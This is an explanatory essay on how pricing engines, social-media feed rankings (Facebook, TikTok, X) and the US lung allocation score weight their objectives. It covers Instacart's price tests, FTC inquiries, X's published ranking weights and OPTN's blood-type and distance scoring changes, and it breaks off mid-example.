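The delivery platform Instacart bought Eversight, which makes price-testing software, in 2022. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), a joint study by Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and the journalism organisation More Perfect Union, looked for the effects. In five tests in September 2025, 437 volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from a given Safeway or Target store to their Instacart baskets at the same time and sent in screenshots. The researchers could use 193 submissions.

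About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals differed by about 7%. Groundwork Collaborative puts the possible cost to a family of four at $1,200 a year, but a family would lose that much only if it always got the most expensive basket instead of the cheapest. Instacart says it assigned customers to prices at random. If so, few families would lose that much. The data are consistent with random assignment. The researchers checked whether age, income, race, gender or past use of Instacart explained who paid more, and found only small differences that could be due to chance.

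This study came closer to identifying the objective than the Uber one, mainly because Instacart had advertised the software, Eversight, to retailers. Instacart claimed that Eversight could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and its "incremental margins", the extra profit on each additional sale, by 2% to 5%. Instacart's chief executive told investors that the technology showed which products customers were more price-sensitive about. At Target, Instacart was setting the prices itself, and it said it had been testing how much to add to cover its costs.

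Instacart describes the purpose more kindly, saying the tests can show retailers where to invest in lower prices for all customers. Both accounts can be true, because a store that knows its customers watch the price of eggs but not of crackers can make more money by cutting the price of eggs and raising the price of crackers, just as the profit-maximising seller above charged €50 to one group and €80 to another. Shoppers took part in the tests without knowing it, and so supplied the estimate of demand. Neither account indicates whether anyone gave a weight to what shoppers spent.

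Instacart stopped the tests in December 2025, after what Fortune (2025) describes as alarm over the findings. It promised that two families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would see the same prices, according to BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation*. Volunteers can check this published constraint by comparing screenshots. It limits only price differences between customers, so a store could keep the promise while charging everyone more.

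### Two federal inquiries

The FTC has more power than any researcher to find out what pricing engines maximise, since it can order companies to answer questions. It first tried in 2024, when it sent orders to eight firms that supply pricing tools or advice. In January 2025 its staff summarised documents from six of them (FTC, 2025). The six, which included Mastercard and McKinsey, together had at least 250 clients. Their tools could draw on a shopper's location, past purchases and mouse movements. Several suppliers advertised revenue growth of 2% to 5% or margin increases of 1% to 4%.

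Those figures are evidence of what the tools are sold to do. The summaries contain much less on actual prices. In one example, a parent chooses fast delivery for infant formula, and a retailer could infer that the parent is in a hurry and less sensitive to price. The examples are all hypothetical, and staff had not yet established any effect on what people pay. Some suppliers also disputed that their tools set individual prices.

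The FTC's next chairman, Andrew Ferguson, closed the study. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) started another, this time sending orders to companies that set prices themselves: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Smalley (2026), in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, quotes the agency as saying it "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the first study. The companies must document the "inputs, tools and procedures" behind their prices and, if they use gig workers, those workers' pay. A company could list every input to its pricing engine without saying what the engine maximises, unless the FTC insists on an answer. The companies have 45 days to reply, so the deadline is mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The orders are not an accusation, and the FTC has given no public date for its findings, as James (2026)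 notes in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*.

### Naming the interests left out

For the seller with the €50 cap, a useful disclosure could be short:

> The software chooses the most profitable price. It does not count what customers save or lose. The price is capped at €50 and is the same for everyone. Without the cap, today's price would be €60. The software estimates demand from past sales and price tests.

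A list of weights would leave out the second sentence. The fourth shows whether the cap has any effect, which the number 50 alone does not. The operator could calculate the effect by running the software again without the cap, although the result would change with demand and need regular updates.

The part about data is closest to what regulators have asked for. According to PPC Land, the FTC's proposal suggests that a seller might satisfy it by saying that a price is based on the customer's estimated willingness to pay, derived from their previous purchases. That would help someone who wants to correct the data or shop elsewhere. But because the statement leaves out the objective, it would be equally true of a shop that charged customers the most they would pay and of one that gave discounts to those who couldn't afford the usual price.

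An operator can't list everyone its prices might affect, but it could reasonably start with people whose money or time depends directly on the engine's choices, and with harms that others have already measured. For Uber, these would include drivers' unpaid waiting and unpredictable pay. Binns and colleagues would add the congestion and pollution from cars driving without passengers.

Even a formula with a large λ would omit some of these interests. James reports that in a September 2025 US survey, 72% of recent Instacart users did not want the company to charge different people different prices for any reason. Consumer surplus measures only how much money buyers save, so charging them all the same price does not by itself increase it.

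## Feed-ranking weights that became public at Facebook, TikTok and X

The public knows more about how social media companies rank their feeds than about Uber's pricing engine, whose objective is unknown outside the company. Journalists obtained ranking documents from Facebook and TikTok in 2021, against the companies' will. Twitter published its weights in 2023, and did so again as X in August 2026.

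All three use a weighted sum in which most of the objectives are predicted probabilities, such as the probability that a particular viewer will like, reply to or report a post:

score = w1·P(like) + w2·P(reply) + w3·P(report) + …

If P(like) is 0.10 and P(reply) is 0.02, weights of 0.5 and 5 give the post a score of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The same post will usually score differently for another viewer because the probabilities differ, even though the weights are the same. Some terms use an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability.

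### Leaks from Facebook and TikTok

From 2017, Facebook's formula gave an emoji reaction (such as love, sad or angry) five times the weight of a like. The Washington Post reported this in October 2021 from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had disclosed. The Wall Street Journal had earlier described a related points system from 2018, in which a like earned one point, a reaction or plain reshare earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30.

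The five-fold weight applied to love reactions as well as angry ones. According to a 2020 document, users clicked like 63 billion times a week, love 11 billion times and angry 429 million times. Even at five points each, the angry reactions would have added up to only about 3% as many points as the likes. But they were concentrated on certain posts. If a viewer had a 10% chance of liking a post and a 3% chance of reacting angrily, the anger term would add 0.15 to the post's score and the like term 0.10.

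In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to four times that of a like. In 2019 its data scientists found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Nobody could have learned this from the weights alone, because it depended on which posts made people angry. Facebook cut the weight of all reactions to one and a half likes in 2020, then set the angry reaction to zero that September. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. If that finding is right, the weight Facebook had given to angry reactions exposed users to more harmful content without measurably increasing their activity.

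The TikTok leak contained the formula without the numbers. In December 2021 The New York Times described an internal document for non-technical staff, which gave a video's score as

P(like)·V(like) + P(comment)·V(comment) + E(playtime)·V(playtime) + P(play)·V(play)

where each V is a weight and E(playtime) is the expected viewing time. The document called this a simplified version of the real equation. It also named the aims behind the score, which were to keep users coming back and to increase the time they spent in the app. Without the values of V, a reader can't tell how many likes a minute of viewing is worth, but can see that the formula has no term for reports or for "not interested". The real equation may have had one.

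### Twitter's weights in 2023

The feed-ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the tweet's author then engaged with. Negative feedback had a weight of −74, and a report had a weight of −369.

These weights were already the second set. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) recorded a reply weight of 27 in the first set. Twitter called the earlier weights a legacy of Jack Dorsey's time in charge and replaced them, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

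Twitter also explained in its documentation, quoted in the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, that engineers first set the weights so that each action would contribute about equally to the average score, and later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Under the original rule, a weight depends only on how often people do something. If the average probability of a like is 27 times that of a reply, a reply gets 27 times the weight of a like. The weights were 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, which is a ratio of 27. This could mean that replies were 27 times rarer than likes and that Twitter had no preference between them. If replies were only 10 times rarer, Twitter had raised their influence well above that of likes. Twitter didn't publish the frequencies, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the weight reflected a priority and how much corrected for rarity.

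Narayanan, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, still drew some conclusions from the list. He was glad that it had no term for lingering over a post, because people linger over things they would never choose to share. He also thought the large weight on negative feedback was good for users, who could improve their feeds by spending some time marking what they disliked.

### A formula without numbers

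By January 2026 X had replaced the old ranking model with Phoenix, a neural network based on the design of Grok, the language model of its sister company xAI. The README published with the new code contained the weighted sum and a list of 15 predicted actions. Readers could see that likes and replies counted in a post's favour and that blocks, mutes and reports counted against it. A summary at skills.sh shows that the code referred to each weight by a name, such as REPORT_WEIGHT. X had left out the file with the values, citing security in a comment in the code.

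PPC Land reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised an update every four weeks. The next update listed in the README is dated 15 May. In it, X (2026) added a small working version of Phoenix and software for classifying posts, but this update had no weights either. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI) doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that partial code would make things clearer, since Grok's role in choosing posts remained uncertain.

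Several guides for marketers used the 2023 numbers in place of the missing current ones. On 20 January 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a profile click scored 12 and that a reply answered by the post's author was worth about 150 likes (75 divided by 0.5). The Keyword, a marketing site, also gave 75 as the current weight. On the day of the May update, Glitchwire's *X Open-Sources Its Algorithm Again* (2026) attributed the old ratios to the new code.

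Knowledge Space's *Twitter X Content Strategy and Ranking Factors* lists the old penalties of −74 and −369 under the heading "Algorithm Ranking Weights (2026)". It lists a direct reply as worth "13.5x to 27x" a like, a range that apparently combines the reply's old weight (13.5) with the ratio of that weight to a like's (27). It also equates a repost with about 20 likes, but in both of X's published lists a repost is worth two. PostEverywhere, which sells posting software, correctly dates its table of the same weights to 2023.

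X has never said which weights it was using that spring. Some of the old values might still have applied, but the guides contained no evidence that they did.

### The release of August 2026

On 13 August 2026 X published the weights along with much more of its code. The new codebase was 10 to 15 times the size of the old one, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X wanted people to be able to answer for themselves "whether the system is fair", according to a statement quoted in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). A month earlier Musk had promised that outside reviewers would check whether the running system matched the public code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

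The 2026 values below come from the configuration file in X's repository. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an engineer's reading of the code, agree on the main weights that both report. The table leaves out some minor terms because Phoenix now makes about sixty predictions for each post.

| Predicted action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
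|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Quote | not listed | 5 |
| Share by direct message | not listed | 5 |
| Share by copied link | not listed | 20 |
| Follow the author | not listed | 4 |
| Each second of viewing | not listed | 0.004 |
| Not interested | −74, combined with mute and block | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | see above | −58.8 |
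| Block the author | see above | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

X makes an exception when the viewer and the author follow each other. It adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that this helps only posts the viewer is likely to answer. The bonus adds 0.30 to the score if P(reply) is 0.02, but only 0.015 if P(reply) is 0.001.

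The weight for viewing time is small, but it applies to each second, so a predicted viewing time of 12.5 seconds would add 0.05, as much as a 10% chance of a like. This assumes that the formula uses plain seconds, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may rescale them. If it doesn't, viewing time, a passive signal whose absence Narayanan welcomed in 2023, may now count as much as likes.

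The relative sizes of the weights don't show how much each action contributes to the average score, because that also depends on how often people take the action. A Business Insider analysis, summarised by Social Media Today, concluded that the algorithm now concentrates on driving shares and treats likes as less of a sign of value. The copied-link weight is 40 times the like weight, but if people copy a link 40 times less often than they like a post, the two actions contribute equally. The negative weights are just as hard to interpret. Blocking someone seems a stronger reaction than muting them, yet the block weight is little more than half the mute weight. Perhaps blocks are more common, or X has found that mutes are better evidence of what people want to see, but the weights alone don't show which.

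### "One report cancels 468 likes"

Within a day, many users had concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. On the day of the release, Malk wrote in the thread *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, "One report can destroy your entire post." On 14 August X added an explanation to the code. According to Antipov, X wrote that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. X also wrote that the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

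Suppose that for one viewer P(like) is 0.10 and P(report) is 0.0001. The two terms are then

0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05

−234 × 0.0001 = −0.0234

The report term subtracts a little less than half of what the like term adds. P(report) would have to be about 0.0002, or one in 4,700, to cancel the like term completely.

If somebody reports the post, the formula doesn't subtract 234 from its score, but X may use the report to train the predictor, or its moderators may act on it. According to X's comments in the code, a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, and it counts for ranking only if the post appeared in the person's home feed. This should limit the effect of a group whose members share a link to a post and report it together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is more cautious, because coordinated reports could also affect moderation and other systems outside the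 formula.

The figure of 468 is, however, the number of expected likes that one expected report offsets. Suppose X shows the post to 10,000 people with the same probabilities as our viewer. The 1,000 expected likes add 500 to the total score, and the one expected report subtracts 234, as much as 468 likes add. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, this is the exchange rate between likes and reports, like the number of kilowatt-hours a heating controller will use to avoid a degree-hour. The popular claim is wrong because it applies a rate between forecasts to a report that has already happened.

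X's explanation is also incomplete. X said that reports need a large weight because they are rare and would otherwise hardly affect the score. That is true, but the weight still determines how much each report counts. If reports became half as common and X doubled the weight to preserve their influence, one expected report would offset 936 expected likes, even if nobody at X believed that reports had become twice as serious.

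We can work out the average effect from X's figure for frequency. If reports are 1,000 times rarer than likes, the average report term is 47% as large as the average like term, and smaller if reports are rarer still. But the effective weight depends on how much the probabilities vary between posts. If P(like) ranges from 0.02 to 0.30 across a viewer's candidate posts and P(report) from almost zero to 0.001, the like term varies by 0.14 and the report term by 0.23. Reports would then matter more than likes in ordering these posts, even though the viewer would almost certainly report none of them.

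### Adjustments after the sum

X ranks posts by more than the weighted sum. In this invented example, one post comes from an account that the viewer follows but that doesn't follow them back, and the other comes from a stranger.

| Action | Weight | Followed account: probability | Followed account: contribution | Stranger: probability | Stranger: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
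| Reply | 5 | 0.02 | 0.100 | 0.05 | 0.250 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.0035 | 0.070 |
| Report | −234 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.0005 | −0.117 |
| Sum | | | 0.220 | | 0.253 |

The stranger's post has the higher sum. But X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which reduces the stranger's score to 0.190 and puts the followed account's post ahead. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies the same discount to replies and reposts from followed accounts.

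Another adjustment stops one author from filling the feed. If the followed account already has a higher-scoring post among the candidates, X multiplies the score of its second post by 0.625, which lowers it from 0.220 to 0.138 and puts the stranger's post ahead again. The published settings for this rule are a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the resulting multipliers as 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and about 0.34, because the decay applies only to the part above the floor.

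None of these multipliers shows how much a post's reach will change. Narayanan made this point in 2023 about paying subscribers, whose scores Twitter multiplied by two to four. A post with twice the score might gain much more or much less than twice the audience, depending on which posts it competed against and how early readers responded. Similarly, a post given the 0.75 discount may lose no readers if its nearest competitor scores far lower, or most of its new readers if many posts have similar scores.

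To make room for newcomers, X can also lift one post at a time to around the 15th or 16th position in a feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. Another step trades some score for variety by choosing posts that are less alike. The software that inserts advertisements can also move posts so that each advertisement appears next to suitable material.

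Filters remove many posts. Before scoring, X drops duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts with words the viewer has muted, and posts from blocked accounts. Antipov also lists posts more than 48 hours old, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the age limit depends on where the candidate post came from. After ranking, the system applies safety rules and can hide a post behind a warning or remove it. Strangers' posts must pass 26 more checks than posts from followed accounts. Some of these checks use spam detectors that X has deliberately made over-sensitive, so a post may reach only its author's followers, whatever the ranking weights are.

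Some of these rules involve choices about whose interests to protect. One system looks for coordinated spam in replies, sets the score of any it finds to zero and labels the account's post. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) found that the system doesn't run in threads started by accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers. The system also exempts replies from accounts with grey badges, which X gives to governments and international organisations. X may have had practical reasons, since spam under a popular post reaches more people. Still, these choices set priorities that the weights don't show.

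X is also testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a summary of the labels X has put on their account or posts in the past month. Authors could learn from the summary that a label may have limited their reach, but it doesn't break down the score of any post.

### What X left out

The most important omission is the trained predictor. X published the code that trains and runs Phoenix, and a demonstration model of about three gigabytes. X says in the documentation that the model in use is larger, but not by how much. An outsider can therefore multiply 234 by a probability of a report, but can't obtain the probability that X used for any real post. The 2023 release had the same gap.

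X also withheld the prompts for a language model that looks for spam replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence reports that X excluded them "to reduce gameability", according to a note in the code. The auction that selects advertisements is missing too, and X replaced several thresholds in its safety rules with a dummy value of 9.99.

The reasons for most of the weights are also missing. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found only one change that X had documented from start to finish, the bonus for mutual follows. For the others, readers don't know what X tested, which results it wanted, or whether anyone considered the effects on people outside the platform. 404 Media (2026) reports a study of what the feed amplifies in practice, but such studies are based on the posts people saw, not on X's intentions.

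Without releasing the model, X could publish a table of the average predicted probability of every action and how widely each probability varies between posts. So far it has only published a comparison of how often reports and likes occur. The table would show which weights only compensate for an action's rarity and which give it extra influence. It would contain no individual user's data, and X must already have something like it, because its explanation of the report weight relies on one of the numbers.

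## The US lung allocation score, a system with public weights

For donor lungs in the United States, both the weights and the formulas behind the predictions are public, whereas X published its ranking weights without the predictions they multiply. When lungs become available, software ranks the compatible patients on the waiting list by a score out of 100. Hospitals are supposed to receive offers in that order.

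The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing organs, introduced this score on 9 March 2023. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. The score is a public rule, not a commercial optimiser. OPTN has no profit to protect, and it publishes summaries of the meetings where its committees debate the weights. That makes lungs the best-documented case of published weights, but an easier one than a feed or a pricing engine, although the stakes are higher. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports that in 2024, 3,710 people joined the waiting list, surgeons transplanted 3,340 lungs from deceased donors, and nearly 1,000 patients were still waiting.

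### How the score works

The old system sorted patients into 36 classes, mainly by distance. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could come ahead of a much sicker one at 251. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) sets out the replacement, a weighted sum. For each attribute, a rating scale turns the patient's characteristics into a number between 0 and 1, and the software multiplies that number by the attribute's weight.

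| Attribute | What earns points | Weight, March 2023 | Weight, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Few days of expected life in the next year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Post-transplant survival | Long expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors (a third of the weight each) | 15 | 14.17 |
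| Patient access | Being under 18 when listed (20, later 18.89) or having donated an organ while alive (5, later 4.72) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency | A short distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's | 10 | 15 |

Because the rating scales are public too, anyone can work out how the score trades one factor against another, and dispute it. Under the 2023 weights, one more year of expected survival after a transplant was worth 5 points. Points for urgency rose steeply as expected survival without a transplant fell, from 0 for a patient expected to survive the whole year to about 20 for one expected to live 24 days. A 15-year-old got 20 points for age. If their other points were equal, an adult expected to live 24 days would rank about level with a 15-year-old expected to survive the whole year without a transplant.

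### How OPTN chose the weights

OPTN's lung committee, which includes doctors and patient representatives, first asked how much weight the old system had implicitly given each attribute. Analysts looked for the weights that best reproduced its rankings of patients for adult donors' lungs. They found 81% for proximity, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age. The committee then invited the public and people who work in transplantation to compare the attributes in pairs. The 196 participants favoured children, survival and patients who are hard to match. They gave efficiency a low priority, except for those who worked for organ procurement organisations (OPOs), which recover organs and offer them to hospitals.

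The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses the national data, simulated several sets of weights using two years of patient data. These are the results when survival before and after the transplant had equal weight.

| System | Waiting-list deaths | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 435 | 195 |
| Efficiency weight 10% | 260 | 353 |
| Efficiency weight 15% | 269 | 283 |
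| Efficiency weight 20% | 280 | 236 |

Raising the weight from 10% to 20% would have shortened the median journey by 117 miles but led to 20 more deaths. The committee chose 10%. It also weighted survival before and after the transplant equally, in line with the public exercise, although counting survival on the waiting list twice as heavily reduced simulated deaths further, to 231. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew trade-off curves for the committee, which showed that children would gain nothing more from a weight above 30%.

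Few operators can have chosen their weights with this much care. But the simulations contained a mistake.

### Five points that came to less than half a point

Patients with blood type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, who are about half of all donors. Type AB patients can accept lungs from anyone. The score was supposed to make up for this, with up to 5 points for blood type. The rating scale was

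rating = (100^x − 1)/99

where x is the proportion of donors whose blood type the patient can't accept. For type O, x is 0.50 and the rating is 9.1%, so a type O patient received 0.455 points out of the 5. Type B got 0.2439, type A 0.0455 and type AB nothing.

The committee had picked a steep curve for blood type, antibodies and height to help the patients who were hardest to match. Some patients have antibodies against nearly every donor, so they can get almost all of the 5 points for antibodies. Blood type also had a weight of 5, but no blood type rules out more than half of donors, so nobody could get more than a tenth of those points. Being type O counted for as much as 33 extra days of expected survival after a transplant.

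*Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023) reports that the committee considered giving blood type more weight. It decided against this because simulations indicated that type O patients would do better under the new score anyway, and more points looked like an unfair advantage. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) predicted that the transplant rate for type O patients would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93. The committee did add transplants by blood type to its plan for monitoring the new system.

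The first monitoring report came out in July 2023. In the three months before the change, 308 type O patients received transplants, compared with 276 in the three months after, while the numbers for every other blood type rose. Type O patients were still about half of the waiting list, but their share of transplants fell from 45.8% to 35.4%. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients fell from 86.3% to 67.5%, with the rest going to patients with other blood types. Type O patients also waited longer and were sicker than others by the time of their transplant, though they had been no sicker when they joined the list.

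SRTR staff then found that the simulation had been wrong because it let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the extra type O transplants it predicted could therefore never have happened.

The committee tried weights on blood type from 0 to 20% and concluded that it was better to keep the weight at 5% and change the scale. Its leaders looked at 11 scales and put six to the full committee. The chosen scale stretches x so that type O scores 1, then applies a gentler curve with a base of 25 instead of 100. This gave type O the full 5 points, type B 2.2382 and type A 0.3032. Because the weight stayed the same, a published list of weights would not have shown the change. OPTN allowed two weeks for public comment instead of the usual 45 days or more, and the new scale took effect on 27 September 2023.

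The 0.455 had been in OPTN's written policy all along, so anyone could compare it with the nominal 5 points and ask whether it was enough. But no one could tell from the number alone that type O transplants would fall, because that also depended on who else was on the list and how many points they had for other things. The simulation was meant to predict the effect, but its prediction was wrong. OPTN found the fall by counting transplants by blood type. Publication was more useful for fixing the problem, since people could see the exact formula at fault and comment on the six alternatives.

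### Did the repair work?

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared adults on the waiting list in the roughly 200 days before and after the repair, adjusting for urgency, expected survival, height, antibodies and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose 29%, from 0.40 to 0.52 times the rate for type A patients before the repair. The rates for the other blood types did not change significantly.

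Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if OPTN had used the new scale from the start, with the same number of transplants overall.

| Blood type | Change in transplants | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| O | +57.8 | −4.6 |
| A | −48.5 | +4.1 |
| B | −9.5 | +0.7 |
| AB | about 0 | 0 |

Total predicted deaths were 104.5 under the old scale and 104.6 under the new one, so the case for the repair is that it shared the risk more fairly, not that it saved lives overall. The estimate is exploratory because the researchers couldn't fully separate the scale's effect from changes in donor supply.

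They also noticed that the repair reduced the advantage of taller patients, though it wasn't meant to. Before the repair, a patient 175 cm tall had a transplant rate 1.65 times that of a patient 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42. Changing the scale for one attribute in a weighted sum changes how much all the others matter, and Lyden and colleagues warn that the direction of the change can be counterintuitive.

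OPTN (2025) summarised two years of data at the lung committee's October meeting. Compared with the two years before the 2023 score, deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly among type O patients, and transplant rates had risen for everyone. But rates had risen more for the other blood types, so the gap between them and type O was wider than under the old system. Lyden and colleagues point out that the score was not designed to equalise transplant rates, since blood type carries 5 points and survival carries 50. Publishing the weights ought to prompt people to debate whether the gap is acceptable. The committee thought it was too wide and planned to change the blood-type points again, but had to set that aside to deal with a different problem.

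### When the published order isn't followed

An OPO is supposed to offer lungs to patients in the order of their scores. Sometimes it skips patients and offers the lungs to someone further down the list, which OPTN calls allocation out of sequence. Across all organs, OPOs skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. For lungs, HRSA put the figure at about 15%. *Expedited lung allocation in the era of continuous distribution* examined 3,136 lung offers that led to transplants and classed 9% as expedited. The expedited offers bypassed a median of 54.5 patients each, and their recipients had lower scores and were less urgently ill.

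Lack of time is one reason for skipping the order. A hospital has an hour to answer the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so working through the top 20 patients can take 11 hours. The donor's family may not be willing to wait that long. One OPO representative told the committee that their organisation had skipped the order for five sets of lungs that year, four times because the family or the donor's hospital had run out of time and once because a transplant centre pulled out late. Some committee members think some skipping is necessary to avoid wasting organs. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that skipping tends to send medically complex lungs to less severely ill patients. This is consistent with that view, although skipping for convenience could produce the same pattern.

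Skipping patients on the ranked list weakens the weights unevenly. Type O patients received 87% of type O donors' lungs when OPOs followed the order and 78% when they didn't. Skipping also makes the forecasts less reliable, because the newer simulation model was trained on data that didn't distinguish between lungs placed in and out of sequence. The model therefore can't show what the published score would do if every OPO followed it.

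Publication helps because an official order lets people define a skip and count the patients who lost their turn, but someone still has to do the counting. HRSA launched a public dashboard of skipped allocations in 2025, but it has much less information on why they happen. OPOs must give a reason for each skip, but when committee members asked for the totals, HRSA's representative said the information was of low quality.

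### More weight on distance

HRSA believed the 2023 score had made skipping worse. Under the score, lungs travel further and patients from more hospitals appear near the top of each list, so OPOs have more calls to make. Skipping had increased most where distances had grown. In October 2025 OPTN's board told the lung committee to simplify matters before making further changes to how the score treats blood type.

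Skipping had already declined in recent months without any change to the score, and nobody had shown what caused it. At the committee's meeting on 17 November, 12 members voted for no change until they had monitored the trend (OPTN, 2025). When asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine chose an efficiency weight of 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later the board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. According to the board meeting summary, skipping was by then approaching its level before the 2023 score (OPTN, 2025), but some board members doubted that the improvement would last once people felt less closely watched.

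The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. OPTN raised the efficiency weight from 10 to 15 and multiplied every other weight by 85/90 to keep the total at 100. Full points for type O fell from 5 to 4.72. The new distance scale is a much bigger change than these. The formulas in OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) give these points.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Points before | Points after |
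|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 13.2 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.75 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.75 |

Between 100 and 400 miles, distance matters about as little as it did before. Between 400 and 1,000 miles, the difference has grown sevenfold, from about 1.25 points to 9, although the weight rose by half.

Suppose type O lungs become available, and two patients have equal scores apart from blood type and distance. One is type O and 1,000 miles away, and the other is type AB and 400 miles away. Under the old rules, the type O patient would have led by about 3.7 points. Now the type AB patient leads by about 4.3, even though that patient could accept lungs of any blood type and the type O patient could not.

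Such cases may be rare enough to make little difference overall. In the simulations, this option shortened the median journey by about 100 miles and cut the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Transplant rates barely moved for type O patients and may fall a little for children and the shortest patients. Waiting-list deaths rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. They rose more clearly above a weight of 15%.

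### The public dispute

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient organisation, wrote to HRSA and OPTN in February with the support of 17 other groups. It asked why the board had overridden its own experts, when the public would have a say, and why the change was needed if skipping had largely stopped. It also said modelling showed the change "will negatively impact waitlist mortality". This claim is stronger than the modelling supports, because the simulated increase was within the margin of error. But the committee shared the underlying concern, and an SRTR representative had warned it that the disadvantages of short stature and type O blood multiply when a patient has both.

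In June, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) strongly opposed the change. ISHLT (2026) argued that the weights were probably not the cause of the skipping, because skipping had also risen for livers and kidneys after OPTN began sharing them more widely, without any composite score. It also objected that OPTN had made the change before completing the extra modelling the lung committee had requested. HRSA responded to such criticism by saying that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list, and that OPTN could adjust the score again if the data showed harm.

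People can misdescribe weights even when they are public. On 20 May a member of the public, commenting on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, asked the board to reverse its decision "to remove five points from the biological disadvantage category". The table on the same page shows that biology lost only 0.83 points, from 15 to 14.17. The rest came from waiting-list survival, post-transplant survival and patient access, which lost 1.39 each. A commenter in June, apparently using a revised template, wrote that the points came from "categories describing a recipient's medical condition". That is more accurate, but it omits the cut to the points for children and living donors. OPTN's page was also unclear, because it still labelled the old weights "Current" two weeks after they had been replaced.

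Anyone with the table can quickly correct the commenter's arithmetic, but the commenter was right that biology now counts for less. The drop is larger than the table shows because type O patients' 4.72 points are now set against a much wider spread of points for distance, which readers can see only from the formulas.

The comment period closed on 3 July, eight weeks after the new weights took effect. Shortly before it closed, the Lung Transplant Foundation said nearly 350 people had used its website to send comments. The emergency measure lapses after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent, which it doesn't seem to have decided yet. No results appear to be public. OPTN planned to give the lung committee monthly figures and a detailed report every three months, with deaths and transplants broken down by blood type, height and age, and skipped allocations by blood type and height. These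 may miss some of the harm, because few patients die on the waiting list in any one month and, as the SRTR representative told the committee, people who wait longer may survive to their transplant but be in much worse condition by then.

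## Whether outsiders can audit the weights

People outside a company may want to find out what its weights are, or to check that it uses the weights it has published. A drivers' group, for example, might try to work out the weights in Uber's pricing engine from fares and payments, because Uber hasn't published any. A researcher might want to check that X's live feed uses its published ranking weights. The lung score needs less auditing of either kind, because a hospital can recompute its own patient's score from the public formulas.

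### Working backwards from decisions

Inverse optimisation works backwards from the option a system chose to find the weights that would have made that option the best. OPTN's analysts did a version of this when they calculated that the old lung rules behaved as if proximity had a weight of 81%.

Suppose a heating controller rates each plan out of 10 for comfort and for saving energy, and picks the plan with the highest value of

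w·(comfort) + (1 − w)·(saving)

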